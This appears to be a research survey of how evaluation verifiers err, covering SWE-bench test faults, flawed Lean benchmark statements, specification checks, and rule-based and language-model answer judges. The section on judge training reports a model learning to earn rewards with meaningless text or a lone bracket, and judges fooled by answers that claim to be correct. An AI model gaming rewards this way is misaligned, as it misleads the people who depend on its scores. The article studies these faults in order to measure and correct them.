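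This share can't be applied to the whole benchmark because, as in the TinyV study, problems that a model often fails are more likely to have faulty checks. If the 362 problems outside the sample had no faults, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 of 500, or 16.4%. The sample also provides little evidence about missing tests, since problems with weak tests are easier to pass and so less likely to be included.

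If all 82 problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI suspects that the model's training data included the answers. One task, again from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The resulting patch may well work, so accepting it is not necessarily a false positive. But an equally good patch from a model that had not learned about the parameter would fail, so the score depends partly on each model's training data.

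OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, which it later audited too. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that about 30% of the 731 public tasks, or roughly 220, are faulty, with overly strict tests as one of four kinds of fault. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate is for the entire public set, but it combines the four kinds of fault, so it does not give the share of tasks whose tests reject correct patches.

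OpenAI conducted both audits. It sells models that these benchmarks rank, and a finding that the remaining problems are broken makes its models' failures look less serious. But it had helped create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-bench Pro, so each audit also exposed one of OpenAI's own mistakes. Anyone can check the Pylint and SymPy examples, which are public. Epoch AI, which runs SWE-bench Verified independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

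SWE-bench Pro is also missing tests. Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 of its tasks, all of which at least one agent had passed. The average score fell by 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, although Pro is much harder for agents. A difficult benchmark can therefore still accept many wrong patches, and some of the difficulty may come from tests that no reasonable patch would pass.

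### The price of a stricter suite

A program has to pass every test, so adding a test can make a passing program fail but can never make a failing program pass. On a fixed set of programs, a new test therefore cannot increase the number of false positives or reduce the number of false negatives. The opposite holds for removing a test. Whether a new test is worth having depends on how many wrong programs it rejects for each correct one.

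PatchDiff's sample gives an idea of this trade-off. If SWE-bench adopted every test that separates an agent's patch from the human one, it would reject all 77 patches in the sample, of which 22 are wrong, 4 are correct and 51 are undecided. Losing 4 correct patches to remove 22 wrong ones seems worthwhile. But the undecided patches differ from the human patch in ways that the issue does not settle, so rejecting them would in effect make the human patch the specification.

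SWE-ABS has the same problem despite its two rounds of loosening. Its developers inspected the results for all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them still required details of the human patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. If they had left out the 53 tasks instead, there would have been 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the 11,041. The 10.6% that they call a "false-negative rate" is the share of tasks affected (53 of 500). The share of correct patches that the uncorrected tests would have rejected could be higher or lower.

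The team also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. Nearly half had faulty logic, and about a third fixed the main case but missed others. The categories account for all 100 patches and include none for correct patches, so this exercise does not measure mistaken rejections. The drop in scores also depends on which model writes the tests. On 50 tasks, tests by the open model GLM-4.7 lowered the average score by 15.9 points, and tests by GPT-5 lowered it by 19.4. Either GPT-5 caught more errors or its tests were too strict, and the scores alone don't show which.

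Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that mistaken rejections can be common. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study in which the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of "base-model samples that extended tests reject". On inspection, only about half of these apparent false positives were wrong. If half of SWE-ABS's rejections were also mistaken, the share of wrong patches would drop from about 20% to 10%, close to Wang and colleagues' estimate. MBPP's exercises are very different from repairs to large projects, so this calculation only illustrates how sensitive the figure is to mistaken rejections.

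Models also write broken tests. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model wrote new tests to repair suites that accepted known-wrong patches. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected even the reference patch. Such tests are easy to catch by running each one on the human-written reference patch and discarding it if it fails, as UTBoost and SWE-ABS both do. This check misses tests that accept the human patch but reject other correct ones. Finding those requires several correct patches that differ from each other, which SWE-ABS's equivalent rewrites are meant to provide. But a rewrite starts from the human patch and may resemble it more closely than an independent solution would.

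Some over-strict tests can stay as they are if the task description changes. For the Pylint task, one added sentence asking for a function called `get_annotation` would make it fair for the tests to import that function. It would also reveal part of the design and make the task less like a real issue, whose author would not know what the function should be called. Changing the description can't make up for a missing test, because the suite would still accept the same incorrect solutions.

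### What maintainers would merge

Tests are a substitute for the judgment of a project's maintainers, who decide which patches to merge into the official code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review AI patches directly. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the most recent being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31 had failed.

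Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and did not reveal which patches were human. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates imply that the maintainers would have merged roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the score under maintainer review was 24 percentage points lower than under SWE-bench's tests with the adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

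The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The first group are false positives on almost any view of what the tests are for, while the second group are false positives only if the tests are meant to show that a patch is fit to merge. SWE-bench's tests don't examine style, so no number of extra behavioural tests would catch the second group. The mix of reasons also changed between models. The main advance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality.

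Minor objections do not explain the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower bar, but the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the tests.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage relative to ordinary work because they had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR does not claim that the agents would be unable to satisfy a maintainer. Other conditions favoured the agents, since the maintainers ignored the lack of new tests, which they would normally require, and METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches.

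The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, allow a small check for false negatives. The maintainers considered a failed patch valid on only one issue. METR concludes that SWE-bench Verified rarely rejects good patches, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%. But the samples are very different, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and its two published examples come from projects that METR did not cover. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true share of almost 20%. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than whether the code works. They turned down a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so they probably also turned down some working patches that the tests had wrongly failed.

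## When a formal statement says something else

A machine-checked proof covers every input, but someone has to write the statement it proves, and that statement can differ from what its author meant.

In Lean, such statements have a fixed form. A mathematician could write "the square of an even integer is even" as

`theorem square_even (n : ℤ) (h : Even n) : Even (n ^ 2) := sorry`

The first bracket introduces an integer n, the second adds the assumption that n is even, and the conclusion follows the colon. `sorry` stands in for the proof. `Even` is defined in Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain. Benchmarks for provers (programs, usually language models, that write proofs) consist of such statements, and a prover scores a point if it replaces `sorry` with a proof that Lean accepts.

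The statements in these benchmarks are normally translations of problems written in English. If the translation is easier than the original problem, Lean can accept a proof that does not solve the original, which is a false positive. If the translation is false, it has no proof, so Lean rejects even an attempt that follows a correct solution of the original problem, which is a false negative.

### Missing conditions

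If a formal statement leaves out one of a theorem's assumptions, it makes a stronger claim, which may be false. One problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, concerns 997 points in a plane, with the midpoint of every pair coloured red. The task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the first Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so this version was false and therefore unprovable.

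A missing assumption can also be harmless. One exercise in ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems, is about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V. The task is to find a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues call that condition essential, but the Lean statement is true without it. The null space has a complement in any vector space (by the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts), and the complement has both properties. A proof of the Lean statement therefore also solves the exercise.

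Omitting a condition from the conclusion, by contrast, makes a problem easier. Another exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312. With p = 1, the subgroup contains only the identity element, so it is always normal and the exercise is trivial. Omitting an assumption does not make a problem easier, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically do.

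### A dropped part of the question

Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly competition-level problems, include only the inequality, so a prover can get full marks without determining when equality holds.

Sometimes the translation replaces the goal with a step towards it. In a 1981 Olympiad problem, three rules define a function f, and the task is to find the value of f(4, 1981). The Lean statement instead requires a formula that gives f(4, y + 1) from f(4, y), which is useful for finding the value but isn't the value itself.

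Problems that begin with "find" cause a similar difficulty because a theorem has to state what it proves. Many translations include the answer, which leaves the prover to confirm it. For this reason, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) provides two corrected versions of the benchmark. One keeps the answers and adds them to the English text so that it matches the formal statement. The other removes them, so a prover has to find each answer before proving it.

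### Assumptions that contradict each other

Any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If no object can satisfy a theorem's assumptions, the theorem is vacuously true, and proving it establishes nothing about the conclusion.

An earlier version of CombiBench contained a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other. It concerns an infinite word made of two letters that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest such period. The translator expressed "smallest" as "no N′ less than N is a period". But in Mathlib 0 counts as a period, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. Since N is greater than 0, the assumption implies that 0 is not a period, which is false for every word. A model proved the theorem by deriving this contradiction, without any reasoning about words. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 as well fixes the statement.

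The number 0 causes the same trouble in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems. One problem assumes that the terms a_d of a sequence, summed over the divisors d of n, equal 2ⁿ for every positive n. The Lean version omits "positive". Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies 0 = 1, which makes the theorem vacuous.

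### Subtraction and division

A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type. The natural numbers have no −1, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Mathlib also defines both x / 0 and the real square root of −1 as 0. These definitions are consistent and save a lot of work in the library, but they differ from the symbols' usual mathematical meanings.

They can even reverse a claim. A problem in FormalMath compares two sets of numbers, with a and b ranging over the positive whole numbers:

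- M contains a² + 1, so M = {2, 5, 10, 17, ...}.
- N contains b² − 4b + 5, so N = {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, ...}.

In the original problem, M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers and computes b² − 4b first. For b = 1, 2 and 3 the difference should be negative, but Lean's natural numbers cannot be negative, so it returns 0, and adding 5 gives 5 each time. In Lean, N is {5, 10, 17, ...}. This set lacks 2, which is in M, so M is not a subset of N and the formal theorem is false.

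Division of natural numbers also drops the remainder. In one statement, 5 is given as the smallest n for which 1/2 < n/9. In Lean, 1/2 is 0 and n/9 stays at 0 until n reaches 9, so the smallest n is 9 and the statement is false.

The same conventions can make an impossible task easy. No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 does.

A formal statement can have several faults at once. A problem in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from DeepSeek, gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in terms of a quantity u, defined as y − 2x. The Lean version does not define u. It also requires the formula to hold for every exponent n, although each solution has its own n. Even if both faults were fixed, the statement would still be false, because the English text had swapped x and u in the formula.

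### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. These benchmarks circulate in several editions, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total. The team wrote 12 automatic checks. One tries to prove from the assumptions that each divisor in a statement is not zero, and reports a finding if it cannot. Others look for numbers that refute the theorem or for contradictory assumptions.

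The checks produced 4,833 findings, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 subtractions of natural numbers where Lean might return 0 instead of a negative result. The team counts 398 findings as mechanically certified, meaning that Lean can confirm the fault. Half of these (199) are axioms in ProverBench, which are claims assumed without proof. A prover could cite such an axiom instead of proving anything, but its presence does not show that anyone mistranslated a problem.

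None of these totals is an error rate. Seven of the 13 variants are editions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements, so the audit counts many faults more than once. One statement can also trigger several checks. Many findings are only warnings, and when the team examined 55 of them by hand, 13 were false alarms. The totals also omit faults of meaning, such as a missing equality case, because the checks cannot detect them.

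The team looked for those by giving language models 92 problems, many with known faults, and asking about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real.

Ospanov and colleagues say that they supply a formal proof for every problem in their corrected miniF2F, but the audit lists three counterexamples in each of the two corrected versions. A theorem with a valid proof cannot have a counterexample, so one of the teams must be mistaken about these problems, unless they examined different copies of the files.

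### How corrections changed the scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified faults and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, because all 20 were unprovable. After the correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. They also found that provers scored lower on a corrected edition of ProofNet than on the original, whose statements were often weaker than the exercises.

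The revision of miniF2F shows both effects in one benchmark. Ospanov and colleagues found mismatches between the English and the Lean in more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements, 16 of which had been unprovable. The table shows how many test problems two provers solved before and after the revision, in the version that keeps the answers. The totals in the last row come from the published percentages.

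| State of the original Lean statement | Problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 8 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 → 29 | 37 → 33 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 → 27 | 42 → 36 |
| All test problems | 244 | 179 → 166 | 200 → 181 |

The first three rows account for nearly all of the change in DeepSeek's prover. It no longer solved 17 problems that had been too easy, but it solved 5 that had been impossible, which makes up 12 of its net loss of 13. For Goedel-V2, the same rows account for only 2 of the net loss of 19. The other 17 come from problems in none of these groups, some of which had smaller edits. A prover may also do worse on an unfamiliar wording if it saw the original in training. Ospanov and colleagues suspect this kind of contamination in translation models but did not test for it in provers.

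They also measured how often an accepted proof was a proof of the original problem. They had a model translate the English problems into Lean, kept the translations that human experts considered faithful to the text, and passed these to a prover. With the original miniF2F wording, the best pair of models produced proofs that Lean accepted for 77.5% of the test problems. When the team compared the theorems with the original competition problems and removed the excessively simplified ones, 49.2% remained. Only about 63% of the accepted proofs therefore addressed the original problem, although the kernel had checked them all. With the corrected wording, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, which suggests that most of the loss had come from the benchmark's text.

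A language model used in place of the human experts would have missed some of the bad translations. An automated judge approved translations by a model called Herald for 97.5% of the test problems, whereas people approved 62.7%. But this gap exaggerates the judge's errors, because the judge could approve any of up to 128 translations, while people graded only the first one that compiled.

### Statements written by experts

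Part of the problem is that people assembled these benchmarks quickly, often with the help of language models. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) took much more care with *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months they translated the main results of 50 recent papers by hand, and a team that included specialists in many fields reviewed each statement. They then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to search the statements for errors.

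Only 32 of the 50 papers had no mathematically significant problem. The models found mistakes in the Lean versions of 11 papers. For the other 7, the Lean was faithful but the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity by an expression with the factor log ℓ. If ℓ is 1, this factor is 0 and the bound fails. The unstated assumption was evidently that ℓ is at least 2.

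Careful human review had therefore missed a mistake in more than a fifth of the translations. The team corrected all of these mistakes before publication. By October 2026, provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, so at least those 40 are true. The proofs do not show that the formal statements are as hard as the originals.

Browning and colleagues also mention FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems in Lean, which had 3,604 statements and 511 corrections for mistranslation. One correction may change several statements and one statement may need several corrections, so the error rate may differ from 14%, the ratio of corrections to statements.

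If an open problem is translated into a weaker formal statement, a proof of that statement can be mistaken for a solution to the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124, from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle proved it.

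### When the library changes

A correct statement can become incorrect later, because its meaning depends on definitions in Mathlib, which changes every day. If a new release required a period to be greater than 0, the vacuous CombiBench theorem would mean what its author intended, although nobody had edited it. The opposite change could make a good theorem vacuous, also without any edit. This second case would count as distribution shift, because the assumption about Mathlib was true when people wrote the statement.

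Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that updates can change the meaning of a statement or stop it from compiling, but they do not describe a case in which an unchanged statement changed meaning. In their main example, the statement was rewritten. ProofNet originally spelled out the definition of a perfect set because Mathlib did not have one yet, and a later edition uses Mathlib's definition. The two definitions are mathematically equivalent, but a prover working in Lean has to show this before it can use a result about one for the other, so the rewrite can change how hard the exercise is.

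A more ordinary and better-evidenced problem is that several editions of a benchmark share one name. The audit had 13 certified findings for an early Lean 4 edition of miniF2F and 6 for a later copy from the same source. Papers often do not say which edition they used. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state the versions of Lean and Mathlib it was written for.

### Twenty-two targets that Maestro disproved

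A strong prover can expose a false statement by disproving it. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model coordinates several others that work on parts of a proof. If one of them flags the target as possibly false, the system tries to prove its negation or construct a counterexample, and Lean checks the result.

One of the targets came from PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American university competition. The problem concerns a function

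f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + ...

in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. Given that f(2/3) = 3/2, the task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean statement ends with `Irrational (f 1/2)`. Lean applies a function before it divides, so it reads this as f(1)/2.

f(1) is the sum of the coefficients. Infinitely many of them must be 1, because a finite sum of powers of 2/3 has a power of 3 as its denominator and cannot equal 3/2. The sum therefore diverges, and Mathlib defines a divergent sum as 0. This makes f(1)/2 equal to 0, which is rational, so the theorem is false. Writing `f (1/2)` fixes it. The same statement brackets f(2/3) correctly.

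Maestro disproved 22 targets across five benchmarks. Going by Li and colleagues' descriptions, 16 were faulty translations. In one, raising a matrix to a power raised each entry to that power instead of multiplying the matrix by itself. Four were mathematical claims already false in English, including one from a research paper. The last two were about deliberately incorrect programs meant to demonstrate a tool for finding counterexamples.

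The best provers now solve so much of some benchmarks that most of the remaining statements are false. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 589 of the 600 targets in NTP4VC, a benchmark about real programs, and disproved the other 11. On PutnamBench it proved 669, disproved 2 and left one open. The false statements made a score of 100% impossible on both benchmarks.

This method finds only false statements. If a translation is too easy, Maestro proves it and the benchmark counts a success, so the 22 cases do not indicate how many of the other targets were weaker than their originals.

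### Specifications for programs

The targets in NTP4VC are formulas that a verification tool derives from a program and its specification. Their faults resemble those in mathematics. One formula should use the part of a list from position s up to, but not including, position e, but the translation takes the first e − s items and then drops the first s. With the list A, B, C, D, E, F and positions 2 and 5, counting from 0, the correct part is C, D, E. The translation takes A, B, C and drops the first two, leaving only C. The results match when s is 0, so a quick check could easily miss the error.

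People also use language models to write specifications from scratch. A specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes the permitted results. As with assumptions and conclusions in mathematics, a specification is too easy to meet if its precondition is too strong or its postcondition is too weak.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example with both faults. A Java method called `changeCase` swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a precondition that excludes characters such as "+" and "~", although the method handles them. The model's postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter produce some capital letter. The verification tool OpenJML accepted the specification together with the method. The specification would also permit a method that turned every lower-case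 letter into Q and did anything with capitals.

Researchers have measured in several ways how well such specifications exclude wrong programs. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) uses mutation, as SWE-ABS does for test suites. It makes small changes to a correct program and scores the specification by the share of changed versions that fail verification. *MutDafny* (2025) applies mutation to Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to their code. In one of its examples, deleting one `if` block makes a program always return an empty list, yet the program still satisfies its specification.

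To check the mutation score, *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* had people judge 20 model-written specifications, and they considered 8 complete. The sample is too small for a reliable rate. The score can be too high, because a tool may fail to verify an altered program for reasons unrelated to the specification, such as running out of time. It can be too low when an alteration doesn't change what the program does, since a good specification should still accept that program. *Spec-Harness* adds that a single score does not show which part of the specification to repair. For `changeCase`, the precondition has to be weaker and the postcondition stronger.

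*SpecRL* (2026) scores specifications without verifying altered programs. A language model proposes plausible wrong outputs for particular inputs. A computer then evaluates the specification on these outputs, and the score is the share it rejects. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, one weak specification has the precondition that the list has more than one item and the postcondition that the result is at least 0. For the list [3, 5], it rejects −1 but accepts 3 and 6. For the list [4], it accepts any result because the precondition excludes that input. It also rejects −1, the correct result for [−2, −1], but the score misses this error because it uses only wrong outputs.

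A stricter method is to compare the model's specification with one written by a person. *SpecSyn* (2026) does this for C programs, using a verifier to check whether each specification implies the other, so differences in wording do not matter. Writing the reference specifications took so much work that the comparison covers only 50 programs.

All these measures need a stand-in for the intended property. Mutation and *SpecRL* use the existing program, so if that program has a bug, a specification that exactly describes the buggy behaviour gets a perfect score. *SpecSyn* relies on the person who wrote the reference.

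A specification written by a person can also differ from the usual meaning of a task. AlgoVeri, a benchmark of classical algorithms, includes the task of computing the largest flow through a network. The specification for this task treats a connection that appears twice in the input differently from the textbook definition. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, working within Maestro, both wrote the standard algorithm, which passed all of Maestro's tests. During the proof, Maestro found a network on which the algorithm violated the specification. Maestro, with Opus 5, then changed the code and proved that the new version meets the specification.

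Li and colleagues present this as a case where a proof exposed a bug that tests had missed. They are right relative to the specification. But the code already implemented the textbook algorithm before the repair, so for someone who wanted that algorithm, the rejection was a false negative. Maestro treats the specification as fixed, so it could only handle the mismatch as an error in the code.

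## When the inputs change

A verifier's error rate can be very different on different sets of candidates, even if the verifier itself hasn't changed. In Xin's audit, for example, math-verify's default configuration accepted 79.9% of the rewritten keys, all of which were correct. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested the same library on correct answers written by a language model. The library accepted 93% of them on average across four collections of mathematics problems, but only 47% in general science.

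### Mix, share and error rate

Suppose an answer checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers that are integers and 40% of correct answers that are sets, such as {1, 2}. Its overall false-negative rate is the average of these two figures, weighted by how common each type is among the correct answers. If w is the share of sets:

false-negative rate = (1 − w) × 1% + w × 40%

When sets make up 2% of correct answers, the rate is 0.98% + 0.8%, or about 1.8%. When they make up 30%, it is 0.7% + 12%, or 12.7%. The rate rises only because the mix of types has changed, since the checker treats each type as before.

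The mix of correct answers can change even if the questions stay the same. Suppose a test has 700 problems with integer answers and 300 with set answers. A weak model solves 490 of the integer problems and 10 of the set problems, so 2% of its correct answers are sets. A stronger model solves all 1,000, so 30% of its correct answers are sets. The checker gives the weak model about 491 points for 500 correct answers and the stronger one 873 points for 1,000.

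If the share of good candidates changes but they are of the same kinds as before, both error rates stay the same and only precision changes, as the formula for precision shows. A change in the mix of good candidates can instead raise an error rate while barely affecting precision. Suppose the checker also accepts 1% of wrong answers, and half of all answers are correct. If the share of sets among the correct answers rises from 2% to 30%, wrong rejections increase sevenfold but precision stays at about 99%, so someone who monitored only precision would miss the increase.

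Finally, the checker's error rate on a given type of answer can change. Suppose a new model writes its sets in words ("1 and 2") and the checker rejects 80% of the correct ones. If 30% of correct answers are sets and the checker rejects 1% of the rest, the overall false-negative rate becomes 24.7%.

| What changes | Error rate on each type | Overall false-positive and false-negative rates | Precision |
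|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of types | Stays the same | Can change | Can change |
| The share of good candidates | Stays the same | Stay the same | Changes |
| The error rate on one type | Changes | Can change | Can change |

Whether a shift counts as a change in the mix or in an error rate depends on how finely one divides the types. If sets written in braces and sets written in words are separate types, the new model has changed only the mix. The distinction is useful because people who have measured the error rate on each type can calculate the overall rate for a new mix, but they need to measure again if the rate on a type changes.

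Real shifts often combine these changes. Cai and colleagues model a verifier with one false-positive rate and one false-negative rate. They call these rates "effective" because real errors depend on the content of the response. In one experiment, they set the false-negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others.

### Rule-based checkers on harder and broader questions

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training datasets. They had several models answer the problems, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the answer key. Two people repeated this comparison for 1,000 answers, including some from general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

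The table shows the share of correct answers that three rule-based checkers accepted, which is one minus the false-negative rate. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model generated all the answers. The general science questions come from WebInstruct-Verified, a collection that includes physics and finance.

| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average in mathematics | General science |
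|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face (math-verify) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The 86% average in the introduction to *From Accuracy to Robustness* is for VERL's checker, the weakest of the three. VERL's checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. Among the mathematics collections, all three do worst on Skywork-OR1, and they do far worse in science, where answers are more varied. Hugging Face's checker has the highest average in mathematics, but Qwen-Math's is clearly better in science.

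Cleaning up the formatting would not be enough for the checker to accept some of the rejected answers. In one case, the answer key was "n choose 4" and the model wrote the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In another, the key was π/4 and the model answered 45°, and to match them the checker would need the information that the question was about an angle.

Precision was at least 99% in mathematics (after rounding) and between 98% and 100% in science. Precision also depends on how often the model is right, so these figures alone do not prove that the checkers reject nearly all wrong answers. However, other evidence suggests that the false-positive rate is low in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that had no false positives on MATH-500.

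The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Hugging Face's checker accepted 92% of the correct answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models, and a higher percentage from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder problems that only the stronger models solve, because the checker is more likely to misjudge answers to those problems. That would be a change in the mix of problems, as with the 300 set problems above. The explanation is plausible, but the averages can't confirm it, because the reasoning models also write in a different style, which could also cause rejections.

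Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR with different verifiers. With Hugging Face's rule-based checker alone, the model averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. When a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected, the average rose to 57.3%, but training took about a quarter longer. Fine-tuning the small model as a judge made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but training with it gave a best score of only 55.6%. This was because the training itself changed the answers being judged, and after about 450 steps the model being trained had learned to earn rewards with meaningless text or a single "{". In general science, the score on a set of graduate-level questions was 41.4% with rules alone, 35.9% with the fine-tuned judge and 45.0% with a different trained judge.

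### How a language model reaches a verdict

When a rule-based checker fails on some form of answer, a programmer can find the missing rule and add it. A language model has no list of rules to inspect. Its verdict on an answer is a prediction computed from billions of weights, which its developers adjusted during training so that its predictions would fit the training data.

There are three common designs. A generative judge reads the problem, the response and sometimes an answer key, then writes out some reasoning and ends with a word such as "correct" or "incorrect". A discriminative judge gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. A reward model returns a number, which its developers turn into a verdict by choosing a cut-off. A higher cut-off gives fewer false positives and more false negatives.

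Developers train a model as a judge by showing it responses labelled right or wrong and adjusting its weights until its verdicts match the labels. Any feature that helps predict the labels can influence the verdict, even if it has nothing to do with correctness. Suppose all the wrong responses in the training set came from a weak model and contained arithmetic errors. A judge could learn to look for those errors and do very well on similar data. It might then accept a stronger model's wrong answer because the arithmetic is correct.

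*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on responses from today's models have trouble with responses from newer models but handle those from older models fairly well. All the judges tested also did somewhat worse on questions that were not in their training data.

The judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned is another example. It was fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's, all on a DeepSeek model's answers to mathematics problems. Answers consisting of a single bracket would be rare or absent in such data. After fine-tuning, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 23.6% to 29.5% for answers made of empty symbols, and from 21.7% to 35.0% for answers with a misleading opening, such as a claim to know that the answer is correct. For gibberish it fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, so the judge did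 not get worse on every kind of unusual input.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on where in the process people use it. Huang and colleagues tested the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B on answers to the Skywork-OR1 problems. On all the answers, it accepted 88% of the correct ones, with a precision of 98%. On only the answers that Hugging Face's rule-based checker had not accepted, it accepted 34% of the correct ones, with a precision of 64%. The checker had already accepted the correct answers that were easy to match, so relatively few correct answers remained, and those were harder to match. A judge that rechecks rejections works on this second set, so its accuracy on all answers is a misleading guide to its usefulness.

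Training a judge for the task can help a lot with these remaining answers. General-verifier, a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters, accepted 84% of the correct ones, with a precision of 86%.

### Leaning towards acceptance or rejection

Gupta and Joshi conclude that language-model judges tend to accept too much, but their survey includes a clear exception. The table compares the error rates they cite and adds Youden's J. A rubric judge decides whether a response meets each criterion on a list.

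| Verifier | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The language-model judge on MATH-500 and AceMath-7B-RM have fairly similar J values, but they suit different purposes. If half the candidates were correct, about 71% of the answers the judge accepted would be correct, compared with 97% for AceMath-7B-RM, but the reward model would also reject nearly two in five correct answers.

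These rates come from different kinds of test, so they do not show that reward models are stricter than judges in general. The wrong answers used to test AceMath-7B-RM were made by corrupting answers and may have been easier to reject than a model's own mistakes, so its low false-positive rate might not hold for those mistakes. A reward model's strictness also depends on the cut-off. The rubric judges' errors are disagreements with a panel of stronger models, which can itself be wrong. The two rows for MATH-500 are the most comparable, and there the rule-based checker made fewer errors of both kinds.

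Verifiers can also become less accurate when the inputs are harder. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, general-purpose language models acting as judges lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

### Correct answers to hard problems

A judge without an answer key has a harder task because it must decide the right answer itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied such judges on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Fifteen language models each wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the same models then judged samples of one another's work. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

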